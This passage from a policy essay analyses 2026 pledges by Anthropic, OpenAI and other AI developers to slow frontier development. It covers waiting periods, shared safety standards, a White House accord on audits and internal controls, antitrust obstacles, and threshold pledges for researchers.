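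As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait on every leading company, lasting 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend it.

An invented example shows how little progress is lost at present by the shorter wait. If researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the previous model as without AI, and twice as fast with the new one, a 14-day wait loses them the equivalent of 3.5 days' work with the new model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days loses them 15 to 22.5 days' work. But if the new model made them ten times as fast and the old one only twice, the 14-day wait would lose them about 11 days' work. The progress lost under the rule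 therefore grows as self-improvement speeds up, which is also when the rule matters most. Anthropic's 2023 promise had the same weakness.

Reuters attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to investor pressure. The gap also roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises them as two principles for shared industry standards. The first would limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. The second would allow a company to pass each capability threshold only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow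 comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains.

Most of what OpenAI has offered is a proposal for a contract. It did make one unconditional promise, to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI thinks perplexity, alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for thresholds. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they measured perplexity on the same text and in the same way. Publishing the figures would help others check an agreement, but it would also show rivals how close they are to OpenAI. In some theoretical models of a race, that knowledge makes every competitor less careful.

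OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe it could build AI safely. Neither promise depends on what rivals do, but each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. New Zealand worried that France would likewise be the judge of its own promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests "in the normal course of events".

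### What other developers did

The evidence so far does not suggest that restraint is spreading to the rest of the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases gave Google's competitors no reason to think it was holding back, though they don't prove that it ignored Amodei's call, since it could have slowed its training in September and still released models it had already trained.

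Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that one new Claude model appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Before the pause, a rival judging the company by its products would have seen little sign of restraint.

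PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Meta, Google and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, have accepted the White House's voluntary controls, but these do not limit the pace of development.

Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A Chinese company that is catching up has more to gain from an American delay than an American company that is already level. Some Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic forecasting, said such models could undermine the business of the leading laboratories. This gives American companies a commercial reason to want restrictions on their rivals and to fear slowing down alone.

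It is too early to judge the effect of the November announcements, because a company needs more than a few days to change its training plans. The September promise on evaluators is a better test, and OpenAI's quick response suggests that p can be high for a step that requires little sacrifice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

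The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that check whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
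| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

The signatories include several of the companies most likely to race each other, so they could become the core group of a contract. For now, the accord is closer to six similar pledges, all easy to keep, than to a contract. None of its milestones limits how fast a company may improve its models or lets a company resume a dangerous practice because another has broken its word. Each company also hires its own auditor.

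The voluntary accord could still be useful as preparation for a contract. If the auditors use common standards, each company will learn more about how the others behave, and a later agreement could build on that. Nvidia's signature might matter too, because a contract on AI could penalise outsiders by restricting the sale of advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol penalised them with a trade ban. But Nvidia would lose sales under such a rule, so its signature on a voluntary accord is only weak evidence that it would agree to one.

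The accord also won't make outsiders safer, so they won't have that reason to follow. In the earlier chain of pledges, weaker parties stopped because stronger ones had given up what frightened them. A Chinese developer that fears American dominance has just as much reason to fear the six companies once they have auditors.

Unlike states, though, American companies have a government above them that could enforce a contract. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before international coordination. Amodei also thinks that voluntary measures are insufficient. A law would remove each company's fear that its American rivals would continue, but not its fear of foreign rivals.

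Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that White House officials are considering whether to make their accord with the AI industry binding, but that Trump insists nobody can put a brake on AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

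Some critics oppose legal limits because of who would control them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He adds that if only companies with many lawyers can comply with the rules, the leading companies could use them to shut out newcomers. Any contract among strong parties faces the same objection, that it acts as a cartel. The objection is weaker if the rules bind only the companies with the most capable models, since they wouldn't apply to a newcomer until it caught up.

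### Whether one company should stop altogether

None of the companies has offered to stop developing AI altogether while its rivals continue. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

A supporter of a full unilateral pause can use Amodei's own theory of how companies influence each other. He describes a "race to the top", in which people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice and give that reason to the companies they turned down, which pushes those companies to adopt it. If a small improvement can spread this way, a full pause might spread faster. A pause would also be much better evidence of sincerity than a six-week delay. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from investors in November,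 and a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to give up the business those investors had funded.

A pause by one AI company might also influence the government more than it influences rival companies. Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing won over many members of Congress, though not the Reagan administration. If a leading AI company stopped and said the technology was too dangerous to keep developing, Congress might act even if a rival such as Google did not.

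Sceptics think the pause would probably be a one-time move that failed to spread. Potters and colleagues found that followers copied a leader about a third of the time when they knew the leader was making a sacrifice, and 81 per cent of the time when only the leader knew what the project was worth. Suppose the pause helps only if OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX all follow, and that they decide independently. The chance that all four follow is then about 1 per cent at the first rate and 43 per cent at the second. Companies would surely watch each other before deciding, but the difference suggests that a pause would need to convince rivals that they were in danger themselves, as well as show that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice.

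If its rivals did not pause too, Anthropic could not easily try again. A company with a three-month lead loses it by pausing for three months. Amodei admits that the race to the top works less well for a company that is not in the lead. Customers and researchers might also move to competitors during the pause, as other countries took over much of the slave trade after Britain left it in 1807. Mowshowitz replies that a company can still influence others from second place, and that the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei thinks.

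Outsiders would also find it hard to check a pause. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see it start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The documents for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, had already described a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. Embedded evaluators with enough access could confirm the rest, which is one reason to want them before any larger pledge.

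A promise to stop if all the others stop avoids most of these risks, but it may never bind anyone. In June, Tech Trenches criticized Anthropic's call for an option to pause as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A company also gives up nothing by making a promise with such a demanding condition. The promise would mean more if it named the parties that mattered, specified what each must stop and by when, and took effect once enough of them had agreed, as in the threshold pledges discussed earlier.

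Even a vague conditional promise would reveal something about what a company wants, though. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but his argument about the benefits of AI would still apply. If the worry is what keeps Anthropic from pausing, it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and a contract could help. If the benefits are reason enough to continue, Anthropic would rather everyone continued, and it would not sign a contract for a full stop. It might still sign one that only slowed the race.

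### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want a contract, unlike states, face the obstacle of antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main such law in the United States, forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to improve their products more slowly, their customers could complain that the two were no longer competing. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. According to Inc. Russia, Altman has said that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would not look like collusion or let the largest developers shut out competitors.

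A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the law does not allow the defence that competition is itself harmful. If two AI companies agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, they would be defending their agreement with a similar argument.

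Even a conditional pledge might cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had in effect offered, on a public call with investors, to end a price war if the rival did the same. That case was about prices, and a court might be more lenient towards a safety measure. But a company's lawyers would probably prefer a short unconditional pledge, such as "we will wait 14 days", to a longer conditional one, such as "we will wait 90 days if Google does".

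The law therefore pushes companies towards unconditional pledges, which work badly in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies have more freedom to agree on technical standards, which may be why the White House accord concentrates on audits and controls. For limits on the pace itself, Congress could require every company to slow down, or exempt a particular agreement from the antitrust laws. Either way, Congress would make the decision instead of the companies, which would also partly answer the fear of a cartel.

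### A threshold pledge for researchers

Researchers could also each pledge to stop work on making AI more capable once a stated share of researchers at the leading companies had made the same pledge. Nobody would have to give up a job alone, and a company would find it much harder to replace half its researchers than to replace one. American law gives employees more freedom than companies to act together, though the pledge could still look like collusion if the companies organised it.

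The threshold would need careful design. Suppose that four companies have 500 researchers each, and that 300 sign at three of them but only 200 at the fourth. If the threshold is half of all researchers, the 1,100 signatures bring the pledge into effect. The first three companies then lose 60 per cent of their researchers and the fourth loses 40 per cent, so the least cautious company gains an advantage. If the threshold is half the researchers at each company, the pledge does not take effect, and the staff of one company have blocked it. Researchers in China would also have to join, or the pledge would leave American companies in the position their leaders say they fear.

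The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* do not show how many people would sign a threshold pledge. That statement asked the government to act, whereas people who signed a threshold pledge could lose their careers. Senior people would be especially important because others would notice whether they had signed, but many of them own shares in their companies.

The pledge may also weaken over time. Researchers can slow AI development only while companies need them, and Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. People still direct that work, so a large group of them could probably slow it considerably by leaving. If AI eventually does most of the research, a company could lose many of its researchers and continue at nearly the same speed.
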